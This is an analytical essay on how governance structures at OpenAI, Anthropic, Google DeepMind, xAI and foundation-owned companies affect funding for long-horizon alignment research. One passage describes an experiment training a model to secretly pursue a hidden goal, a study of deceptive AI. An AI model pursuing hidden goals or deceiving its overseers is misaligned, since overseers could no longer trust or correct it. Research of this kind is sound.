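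Critics think this makes the nonprofit's control largely theoretical. *OpenAI Report Card*, which a group of critics published a year after the deal, calls the overlap a structural conflict of interest and says OpenAI meets the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Sam Altman, who is one of them. If all eleven Foundation directors voted on whether to replace the business's directors, Kolter and Christiano would need the support of four colleagues, all of whom sit on the business's board themselves.

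Some directors also have commercial ties. Not For Private Gain counted six with links to OpenAI or its market among the ten serving before Christiano joined. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, which are both OpenAI customers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connects their appointment with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, possibly in 2027. A customer's chief executive need not be hostile to alignment research, but his daily work reminds him of the value of better products and probably not of what a neglected study might have found.

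OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. In *Built to benefit everyone*, it also claims to have "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

OpenAI's argument about fragmentation has some merit for research budgets. Directors who sit on the business's board see its budget and can vote to change it. A completely separate nonprofit board would get its information second-hand, and managers might tell it less if they expected it to interfere, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts. But the present arrangement loses part of this advantage because Kolter and Christiano have no vote on the business's budget. They are probably the outside directors best able to judge an alignment budget (Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021), and they are the only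 two who owe nothing to the business's investors.

The memorandum's remedy for divided loyalties is annual training for directors who serve on both boards. Outside lawyers and the business's own chief compliance officer provide the training. It may remind directors which duty applies to a safety decision, but it can't help them much with a compute budget if nobody has settled whether setting that budget is a safety decision.

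Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 gave the Foundation its second nonprofit-only director, about seven weeks before the deadline. The California memorandum calls for a "current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could be read strictly to mean that OpenAI should have moved an existing director instead of adding a new one. The Delaware summary calls only for two directors who are not on the business's board. Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the requirement.

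His independence may matter more than the count. Сизов quotes him as saying that neither the industry nor OpenAI is on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he joined because he thought OpenAI could do a lot to reduce it. A director with these views is more likely than most to ask what the alignment teams lack. But he is one part-time member of a committee whose agenda comes mostly from the company.

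### Who works for the committee

The SSC's members can't check much themselves without staff, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no sign that they had any. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists heads of life sciences and AI resilience, a chief financial officer and a director of operations among them. These jobs all support the Foundation's grantmaking or administration.

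Taylor's testimony suggests that the division of work between the business and the nonprofit was deliberate. He described the business as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". There is a reasonable case for this division. The models, the chips and nearly all the researchers are in the business, and a second safety laboratory at the nonprofit would duplicate work and compete for the same people. The SSC can also question the business's employees at any time.

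But those employees answer to the managers whose decisions the committee is reviewing. A researcher who tells the SSC that her team is short of chips may have to ask the same managers for chips the following month. Two or three technical staff who worked only for the committee could ask about such shortages without worrying how those managers would react, and could check the answers against the company's data.

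Critics sometimes overstate what OpenAI has promised. The memorandum obliges the business to provide what the Foundation reasonably requests, but *OpenAI Report Card* claims that it requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly. If the Foundation never asks for oversight staff, the business breaks no promise by not providing them. The Foundation's directors are then responsible, and nine of them also sit on the board that would receive the request.

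The Foundation can afford to hire oversight staff. At the end of 2025 it had assets of about $167 billion, nearly all of them shares or rights to shares in the business, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Ten oversight staff at $1 million each would cost 1 per cent of the $1 billion that the Foundation planned to spend in 2026. The article, which relays a New York Times report of 1 December, mentions that the Foundation has hired more people this year, but not whether any of them work for the SSC.

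On 16 November OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations that study AI systems, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. If their findings reach the SSC, they could give it an independent view of a model. But evaluating a model's alignment doesn't require judging whether the company spends enough on alignment research, so the assessors may never see how OpenAI allocates its chips.

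### The missing annual report

The business also promised to publish at least one report a year demonstrating its progress towards the mission. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, so critics expected the first report around the same date in 2026. It does not seem to have appeared by early December. The memorandum sets no exact deadline, so OpenAI could argue that a report published by the end of the year would still be on time.

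A report could tell the nonprofit's directors and the public how much compute went to long-horizon alignment research, and whether its share of the total had risen or fallen. The board decides what to report, as Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* explains, so nothing requires it to include these figures. Not For Private Gain listed eight topics it wants OpenAI to cover, including the meaning of "safety and security", the SSC's resources, and what the committee learned about the summer's incidents, but it didn't ask for the alignment budget.

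The attorney general's office could ask OpenAI privately for information about its research compute. Under the memorandum, members of the nonprofit's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior managers of the business every quarter. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission, which could easily include research compute. But OpenAI might not disclose much. In its lawsuit, the office complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas about security incidents mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

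## How far does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust reach?

Unlike OpenAI's SSC, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has no known power to stop a model's release. Its main power is to elect directors, but since the company listed its shares in November 2026, the Trust has needed a board committee's consent to fill the seat that would give it a majority. The founders are likely to control that committee. The trustees can question and advise managers, but only the managers or the board can move chips from one research team to another.

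### A stockholder with no stake

Anthropic's earliest investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin to elect directors in 2023. In the meantime, the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design, and then replaced the committee with a trust. The trust, which Anthropic's 2023 announcement described as "a different kind of stockholder", holds a special class of stock, Class T, that carries votes for directors but no right to profits.

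Anthropic's argument for the trust began with externalities, the costs and benefits that a business imposes on people who have no contract with it. Unlike customers and suppliers, who can bargain over prices, the public can't bargain over the risk of a dangerous AI system. The company therefore wanted most of its directors to answer to the trust as well as to stockholders.

The trust gained seats in stages. At the end of 2023 it elected one of five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Later seats depended on how much time had passed and how much money Anthropic had raised. One fundraising milestone was $6 billion, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post whose writer obtained the charter from Delaware.

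Anthropic had promised the trust a majority of the board within four years, and in April 2026 it announced that directors appointed by the trust now held one. Thirty-eight days later one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. It was hard for outsiders to tell which directors the trust had elected. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first thought Chris Liddell was one of them, but then decided that Anthropic had more likely counted its president, Daniela Amodei. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) concluded by a process of elimination that the trust had chosen Liddell.

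Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, more than four months after he left. By loops's count, the trust had elected three of the six remaining directors, and common and preferred shareholders the other three. The charter at that time let the chief executive break ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the two groups of directors had disagreed about a research budget that summer, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would probably have had the deciding vote.

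### The seventh director

The listing changed how Anthropic fills its board. The trust elects three directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes. The trust also nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press article based on the company's filings.

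Anthropic states on the cover of its preliminary prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the board's directors. The word "generally" allows for an exception like this one. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, also told reporters that a committee controlled by the founders could help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. According to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, he said the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed.

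The trustees can install three of the seven directors on their own authority, one short of a majority. If they chose directors who wanted to triple spending on alignment research, those three would still have to persuade the seventh director or one elected by shareholders.

The rule also restrains the founders. The trust nominates the seventh director, so the founders' committee can reject a candidate but can't choose one. Companies in a commercial dispute often choose arbitrators similarly, with each side naming one and both agreeing on the third. A director whom both the trustees and the founders accept may judge a research dispute more fairly than anyone either side would have picked alone. But if they can't agree on a candidate, the seat could stay empty, as Kreps's did.

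Because the trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, the company counts as a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, the stock exchange where its shares trade. That exempts it from the usual requirement that independent directors choose board candidates. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee.

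The founders' votes come from a single Class F share, held by a company called Founder LLC. Its weight adjusts to stay at 50.1 per cent of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, and a majority normally decides. If there is no majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares, which the public can buy. These details come from Libnanews, a news site that examined the final prospectus. Dario Amodei therefore can't control the Class F share alone, and four founders who cared strongly about alignment research could outvote him and elect three directors who shared their view.

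### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic's original 2023 design for the trust let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained more seats. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that nobody could assess this provision without knowing the thresholds, which Anthropic had not published. If the thresholds were low, a few large investors might be able to abolish the trust.

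Shortly before the listing, loops found no such override in the charter. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent, so the override had to be in the trust agreement, which was private. The charter also mentioned a private voting agreement, which loops thought might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He gives no voting threshold in his summary. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters, and overruling the trust may be one of them.

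The threshold greatly affects how much support the founders would need from other shareholders. The founders have about 1.7 billion Class A shares, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* that include options and some shares that Dario Amodei votes for other people. At the opening price, that is about 9.5 per cent of a company worth $2 trillion. The table shows the support they would need under three hypothetical thresholds, with and without counting the Class F share. It assumes that all the other shares can vote.

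| Share of votes required to overrule the trust | Support needed from other shareholders if Class F counts | Support needed if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 26% | 63% |
| Three-quarters | 45% | 72% |
| 85 per cent | 67% | 83% |

The founders could override the trustees with little outside help if the threshold is two-thirds and the Class F share is counted. If the threshold is 85 per cent and the Class F share is excluded, they would need the support of nearly all the other shareholders. They would also have to win over their staff if the rule requires a separate vote of employees.

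At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. An employee vote would give Anthropic's staff a formal way to exert similar pressure without having to resign. They might well support the founders, who hired them and whose decisions affect the value of their shares. But DT Next reports that some Anthropic employees have called for the company to slow its training of new models. Trustees who wanted more alignment research might find allies among them.

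The trust's designers saw the supermajority override as a sensible precaution. Morley and colleagues describe it in their account of the trust as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees' actions. Anthropic argued in 2023 that it needed a way to correct mistakes because it is rare to get something like this right on the first try.

Fried's work on OpenAI gives another reason to limit the trustees' power. In a paper that Fortune (2026) described before Anthropic's listing, he argued that the directors who dismissed Altman had hurt both investors and their own mission. Altman returned, and the directors and several leading researchers who cared most about safety left. If that is right, trustees who can't easily remove a chief executive are less likely to do similar damage.

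Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients in 2023 that a crisis like OpenAI's couldn't happen at Anthropic, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The trust can't dismiss a chief executive, but the directors it elects could with enough votes. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a repeat was possible, according to TheWrap. The present rules make a repeat less likely, since the trust's three directors can't dismiss anyone without a fourth vote.

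Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point. He told the Associated Press that it "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors or the management". Trustees who disagree with those decisions have to go to the trouble of removing directors, he said, and may not be able to remove a majority. Even if the trust had four seats of its own, it still could not determine everyday decisions about research allocation.

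### Notice, briefings and outside review

The trust has other powers through which it could learn of a problem before it needed to remove anyone. According to loops, Anthropic must notify it in advance of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. This notice would give the trustees time to warn the directors, but such transfers may happen only once in several years.

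The trustees also advise the company and reportedly receive regular briefings on safety. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the dangers of increasingly capable models, the trustees can reportedly ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This may be the trust's most useful power over technical matters, because it means the trustees don't have to rely entirely on what managers tell them.

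A risk report covers the models that Anthropic has or will soon have. A reviewer could conclude that the company's evidence about a model's hidden goals is too weak, which might lead managers to put more researchers on the question. But a reviewer would rarely object that a method Anthropic may need in 2032 is behind schedule.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust elected both to the board, if loops is right about Liddell. Press coverage of the listing names them but doesn't list what the committee may examine. The committee's name suggests that it reviews tests of dangerous capabilities, security and serious incidents. Delaware law would also let the board give it authority over the research budget. Even without that authority, Delaware directors can inspect company records for a purpose reasonably related to their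 duties, so Narasimhan or Liddell could ask how much compute each safety team had received.

### A cut in interpretability research

Suppose Anthropic's interpretability researchers use 2 per cent of its research compute, and managers cut this to 1 per cent for a year to finish a new model sooner. Safety work of every kind took about 6 per cent of research compute in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, so the cut would lower the total to about 5 per cent. If safety tests of the new model took another 1 per cent, the total would stay at about 6 per cent.

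The interpretability team and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and co-founder, would learn of the cut immediately. Kaplan guides the company's long-term research agenda and oversees the development of its main models, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). If he still has both jobs, he would be responsible for both the interpretability research and the model that received its chips. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science, would probably hear about it soon. Christopher Olah, another co-founder, is best known for his interpretability research and could complain directly to Dario and Daniela Amodei.

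Two directors might therefore know of the cut within a day, much sooner than a board usually learns about a research project. Both are executives, and one of them might have approved the cut. The other directors would need someone to tell them.

| | When they would probably learn of the cut | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of research and the chief executive | Immediately | Reverse it |
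| Safety and risk committee | When someone tells its members or they ask | Object, and reverse it only if the board has given the committee that authority |
| Whole board | When a director raises it | Reverse it by majority vote |
| Trustees | In a briefing, if it covers research compute, or when they ask | Object, advise the board and replace their three directors |
| Public shareholders | Possibly never | Ask questions, or try to sue |

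Suppose the trustees heard about the cut at a briefing three months later and objected, but the chief executive and the board disagreed with them. The trustees might need two months to find three new directors, who might then need three months to understand the research well enough to challenge its managers. By then the cut would have lasted eight months. The new directors would still need a fourth vote to reverse it, with four months left.

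The trustees would do better to persuade the directors they already have. Narasimhan runs a drug company, where research often takes more than a decade to produce a drug, so he may be more open to the argument for patience than most directors. He and his colleagues could ask for the cut to be shorter, or for a guarantee that the team would get its chips back afterwards. The trust's powers don't ensure that this would work, but it would be far less disruptive than a fight over board seats.

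Gadinis also expects the stock market listing to help because investors will ask more questions, which Anthropic will want to answer to build trust. Those questions should produce more information about revenue and perhaps about safety incidents, but they are less likely to reveal a cut of one percentage point in interpretability compute. Anthropic gave no figure for its safety spending in the prospectus, although it told investors that it has to divide limited funds among computing power, staff and safety.

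### Founders who run the research

The founders' position may protect long-horizon research better than the trust can. At OpenAI, the outside directors best able to judge an alignment budget have no vote on it. At Anthropic, people who understand the research run the company, sit on its board and control half the shareholder vote. If they share the mission, they don't need to be told why interpretability matters, and they can correct a bad decision without a briefing or a new director.

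There is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders take alignment research seriously. In 2023 a Vox reporter watched Kaplan, one of the founders, lead a meeting of the alignment team (*The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*). The researcher Evan Hubinger was planning to train a version of Claude that secretly pursued the goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to see whether standard training would remove the deception. Kaplan warned him not to assume that the deception would survive, since a model might drop a simple one just because it was inefficient. The research was long-term and had no obvious product, but a founder was helping to interpret its possible results.

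Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, said the company would put safety ahead of profit, according to DT Next. The Straits Times reports that the seven founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have all stayed at Anthropic. The company has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up opportunities, according to NDTV Profit, so shareholders could hardly claim that a month's delay for research had surprised them.

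But this protection depends on seven people continuing to want the same things. Each has shares and options worth around $27 billion at the opening price. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which would still leave each with more than $5 billion. They would also still have an interest in the share price, because a higher price would mean more money for the causes they support.

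The founders may also neglect distant research for reasons unrelated to personal wealth. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Founders who believe this could sincerely conclude that the mission requires putting the next model first. Glenn Davis, who heads a group representing pension funds, told reporters that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves".

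According to a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety and the trust's directors tried to correct them. On the evidence above, the trust's directors would first need the seventh director's vote. If they got it, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. The outcome would then depend on the voting threshold and on whether the employees agreed with the trustees. A dispute about chips for interpretability research seems unlikely to go that far.

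The trust should matter more after the founders leave. Their special votes begin to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. According to Libnanews, the company buys back the Class F share for nothing after another 450 days, so the whole process takes about a year and a half. The Los Angeles Times reported about three years, based on the preliminary prospectus.

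Once five of Anthropic's seven founders had left, holders of Class A shares would elect the directors who don't belong to the trust. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, which would make it harder for outside investors to replace directors quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. If so, the amount of long-horizon research the company does may depend on whom the trustees have chosen to succeed them.

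### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms.

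By mid-2026, Kingston could find only three trustees: Shah, the foreign policy expert Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The two AI safety experts who had once served had left. Kingston thought the trust now covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the danger of losing control of AI. News reports from November describe five trustees, so the trust may since have filled the vacancies.

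Other appointments suggest a similar emphasis. When the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, Shah said that the trust needed leaders who understood AI's effect on competition between countries (Anthropic). Cuéllar had helped lead a California working group on advanced AI models. He wasn't on Kingston's list a few months later. Bernanke, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on banks in financial crises, said on joining that how AI turns out will depend partly on "the institutions we build around it" (Anthropic).

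They can still be good trustees. Kingston points out that Bernanke endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so he is not complacent about the danger. Having run a central bank, he also knows how to question experts who understand a subject better than he does. But a trustee with no background in alignment is less likely to ask why an interpretability team lost half its chips, or to notice that the answer is evasive. High turnover makes this worse, because a trustee who leaves after a year or two may never see the result of a study that began when they joined.

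No public evidence appears to show the trust changing what Anthropic researches. Its visible acts are its appointments of directors and trustees. It could have influenced research through private advice, though Anthropic didn't expect it to intervene in daily decisions. The SSC's record at OpenAI is also limited, but its chair has testified that it asked for two delays. No trustee seems to have given a similar account of the trust's requests to Anthropic.

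## How are research budgets set under other kinds of ownership?

If mission locks affect how AI companies divide their research resources, companies without them should divide theirs differently. Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because its founders wanted a lock and didn't get one. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, an ordinary listed company. No trust or nonprofit elects Alphabet's directors.

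### A laboratory that asked for independence

Google bought DeepMind, then an independent London company, in 2014. As part of the sale, it promised the founders an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never publicly named the members, and there is no sign that they discussed a research budget.

The founders later asked for more, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that nonprofits use, according to Singh (2021), *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who ran DeepMind, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of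 senior Google executives would review their research and its uses.

Those executives might well have stopped a dangerous project, but like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they would probably not have seen projects that were never given chips. DeepMind also depended on Google for its money and most of its computers, so it would still have had to ask Google for both under a more independent, nonprofit-style structure.

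In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined organisation, making him responsible for both long-term research and Gemini, the model behind many of Google's products. Google's top executives presumably decide how much compute his researchers get, since the company's search engine and cloud customers need it too. Hassabis and his research leads can then divide their share, much as Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki do at OpenAI.

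Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was the executive sponsor of its team for the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence in 2024. He had been warning about the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost a similar senior supporter when Ilya Sutskever left the board in November 2023. A sponsor can lose influence quickly under either kind of ownership.

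So a company can employ a substantial alignment team without a lock. Google has not said how much compute the team receives, and even a large figure would be hard to interpret, because Alphabet can pay for research out of its advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise most of their money from investors. A rich parent company might fund more alignment research than a poorer company whose directors cared about it more.

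### The lock that xAI dropped

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a lock and gave it up. Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, with the stated aim of having a positive effect on society and the environment. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's compliance every year, and xAI had to publish a report. On paper, this was stricter than Delaware's reporting rule for public benefit corporations.

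xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024 without announcing it, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites a CNBC report. A year later, Musk's lawyer in his lawsuit against OpenAI still described xAI as a benefit corporation, apparently unaware of the change. Legal experts noted that xAI had never published the reports expected of such a company.

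Comparing xAI before and after it lost its mission lock would in principle be useful to a researcher, because the owner stayed the same. But xAI does not seem to have published the size of its safety staff for either period. The company was also growing so fast that its safety team could have gained people while shrinking as a share of the staff, and both changes could have been unrelated to the Nevada filing.

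The lock was also weak, because it gave no outside body any board seats and Musk controlled the company before and after its removal. If xAI's research priorities stayed the same, we could infer little from that about a trust that can replace directors. The episode shows how easily a controlling owner can remove a lock when nobody else has to agree. At OpenAI, by contrast, the business needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission.

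### Companies that belong to foundations

There are too few AI companies to study statistically, but foundations have owned ordinary companies for generations. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that has no owners and holds a controlling stake in a business. Danish examples include the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company of the same name, and the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer.

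Thomsen (2013), in *Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy*, estimates that foundation-owned companies make up 5 to 10 per cent of the Danish economy but account for the bulk of its R&D spending. Thomsen (1996) studied the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that those owned by foundations seemed to specialise in research-intensive work. Foundations may encourage research, but it is equally possible that the founders who set them up tended to own pharmaceutical companies, which must do research whoever owns them.

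Separating these explanations requires comparing similar companies. In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) followed 394 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with around 50,000 others. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the researchers controlled for size, industry, year and profitability, and made separate comparisons with large companies and with family firms.

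Foundations were stable owners, and their companies borrowed less. With statistical controls, the share of assets financed by owners (equity) was 11 percentage points higher at foundation-owned companies than at other companies, and 6 points higher than at family firms.

An estimated 30 per cent of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10 per cent of others. But this estimate doesn't control for size or industry, and founders normally donate companies that are already established, while many weaker companies fail before they could be donated. When the researchers used controls, foundation-owned companies were no less likely to close or merge than family firms.

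The study's closest measure of how managers invest is an index of long-term behaviour, which combines nine accounting measures and runs from 0 to 1. Foundation ownership raised a company's score by 0.012, about a tenth of the usual variation between companies. Most of the effect came from how the companies financed themselves. Foundation-owned companies scored higher on investment than other companies in general, but not higher than family firms. Thomsen and his co-authors also had poor data on R&D at unlisted companies. Their study is therefore good evidence that foundations are patient owners, but much weaker evidence that this patience extends to R&D.

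Senior managers usually left foundation-owned companies less often than other companies, but this difference disappeared after a loss-making year, when foundation-owned companies had more departures than family firms. The data don't distinguish dismissals from resignations, though the researchers suggest that a family may find it harder to remove one of its own members. A foundation may therefore leave a chief executive undisturbed for several years and then act quickly when results turn bad.

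### Buildings or laboratories?

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) has better data on research because it covers listed companies, which publish more information. The sample includes 296 companies in many countries between 2001 and 2020. Foundations controlled 97 of them, which Schröder and Thomsen matched with companies of similar size in the same industry.

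The study measures investment with and without R&D. After controls, foundation-owned companies spent an extra 0.95 per cent of their assets each year on buildings and equipment, or an extra 1.27 per cent with R&D included. For a company with $10 billion of assets, that is $95 million more a year on buildings and equipment and $127 million more in total, which would leave about $32 million for research. This subtraction is only a rough guide, because the estimate that includes R&D covers fewer companies and is statistically weaker, but it suggests that most of the additional money goes into buildings and equipment.

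Among foundation-owned companies, the unlisted ones invested more and were more profitable than the listed ones, which fits Bernstein's finding that innovation suffers after a company lists. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that pressure from outside shareholders weakens a foundation's commitment to the long term. If so, Anthropic's listing could have a similar effect, although its trust never had the large stake most of these foundations hold.

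Foundation-owned companies were also at least as profitable as their matches, and investors valued them more highly. Fama and Jensen's theory would predict the opposite, since nobody on a foundation's board gets richer when the company does well. The valuation advantage was largest in the life sciences, where customers find it hard to judge a product. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that people may trust a company more when its owner has less reason to exploit them. AI companies also sell something that customers can't easily inspect, so a lock might help them commercially. That would make a lock cheaper to keep, but would not by itself direct any compute to alignment.

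Schröder and Thomsen don't claim that foundation ownership causes these results. Founders with promising companies are more likely to give them to a foundation, which would make foundation ownership look better than it is. They point out, though, that the average foundation in their sample had held its stake for 44 years, and few founders could have predicted profits that far ahead. The companies with the oldest foundations also performed best. But this evidence is limited because companies that did badly enough under their foundations could have failed or been sold, and would no longer appear in the sample.

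Industrial foundations also paid for much of this research. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) adds an acknowledgement missing from the 2018 study, which nine foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped to fund. Schröder and Thomsen also thank several foundations. Foundation funding doesn't make the findings wrong, and both studies report results that don't favour foundations, but independent replication would be welcome.

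### What Carlsberg and Bosch add

A foundation that owns a company can fund research without drawing on the company's budget. Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations* explains that Danish foundations put profits from their businesses into scientific grants. Thomsen's 2013 paper estimates their charitable donations at about 0.5 per cent of Danish national income, most of it for research. The Carlsberg Foundation can pay for a biologist's work at a university even if the brewery's managers see no use for it.

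The OpenAI Foundation can also make grants, but a grant for alignment research may not be enough, because grants are a worse substitute for a company's own research in AI than in brewing. A biologist can buy yeast, but an outside researcher who wants to study how a company trained its latest model needs that company's permission, its data and often its chips.

Carlsberg's founder, J. C. Jacobsen, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to run the brewery's research laboratory, and only later left it the brewery. The foundation was therefore bound from the start to an unusually specific purpose, and its trustees could fairly easily have told if the laboratory had closed. Trustees with a purpose such as benefiting humanity have no comparably clear sign that it is being neglected.

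At Bosch, the German engineering company, a charitable foundation holds most of the shares, but a separate industrial trust holds most of the votes. Decisions about research therefore stay with people who know the industry, and the foundation, which spends its dividends on good causes, has very little say in them.

Employees may matter more than the foundation in some foundation-owned companies. *Foundation owned firms* (2020) compares the policies and finances of foundation-owned German firms with those of similar firms, and examines the effects of codetermination, the German system that gives workers seats on supervisory boards. The results for foundation ownership resembled those for codetermination, so the researchers concluded that employees have more power when a foundation is the owner.

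Employee directors could help a board learn about neglected research. An engineer on the board may hear within days that a laboratory has lost its equipment, while an outside director might not find out until the next report. But employee directors may care more about protecting jobs than about which projects the company pursues, and staff whose pay depends on a product launch won't necessarily side with the alignment team.

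### Novo Nordisk changes its board

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control more forcefully than any trustee or nonprofit director has at an AI company since OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Novo Nordisk makes the weight-loss drugs Wegovy and Ozempic, whose sales had disappointed investors. Management was cutting staff and research at the time, and without knowing the order of events, a reader could easily credit or blame the foundation for those cuts.

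Mike Doustdar became Novo Nordisk's chief executive in August, with the task of reviving Wegovy's sales, Deccan Herald reports. In September the company announced that it would cut about 9,000 jobs, more than a tenth of its workforce. In October it stopped its research on cell therapies, including work on a possible treatment for type 1 diabetes. The old board was still in office when management announced both decisions.

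On 21 October, Novo Nordisk revealed that its board and its controlling foundation disagreed over how much to change the board. According to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk's Board of Directors*, the board had proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a more extensive change. Fortune (2025) described the dispute as one over the pace of change. Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up* quotes a statement by the chair, Helge Lund, that "it has not been possible to reach a common understanding".

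Lund and six other directors stepped down at a shareholders' meeting on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement. The foundation controls 77 per cent of the votes, so the result was never in doubt, as Asianet Newsable points out. Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who already chaired the foundation, became the new chair and said he would stay for at most three years. Five directors remained, four of them elected by employees (Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave* (2025)).

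The foundation therefore decided who should sit on the board, and at least in this case, the long-term owner was more impatient than the directors it removed. Nothing public suggests that the foundation chose which research to stop, but it did not publicly object to the cuts either. BioSpace expected the new board to support Doustdar's restructuring plan, and Sørensen praised "the transformation plans being implemented".

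That may not conflict with the foundation's mission. Management said it would put the savings into diabetes and obesity, including research, and the cell therapy work may have had poor prospects. A company that loses its market can't fund much research in any field. Managers at AI companies can make the same argument, and a foundation that agrees with them won't overrule their decisions.

Novo Nordisk's foundation has powers that Anthropic's trustees lack. It could replace most of the board in under a month without anyone else's consent, and its chair had spent years running the business. It was as well placed as any controlling body to influence a company's research portfolio, but its visible intervention was to change the directors, and it did so after the research cuts.

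### Grades for AI companies

Comparisons among AI companies have to rely on what outsiders can see. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the companies on safety. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

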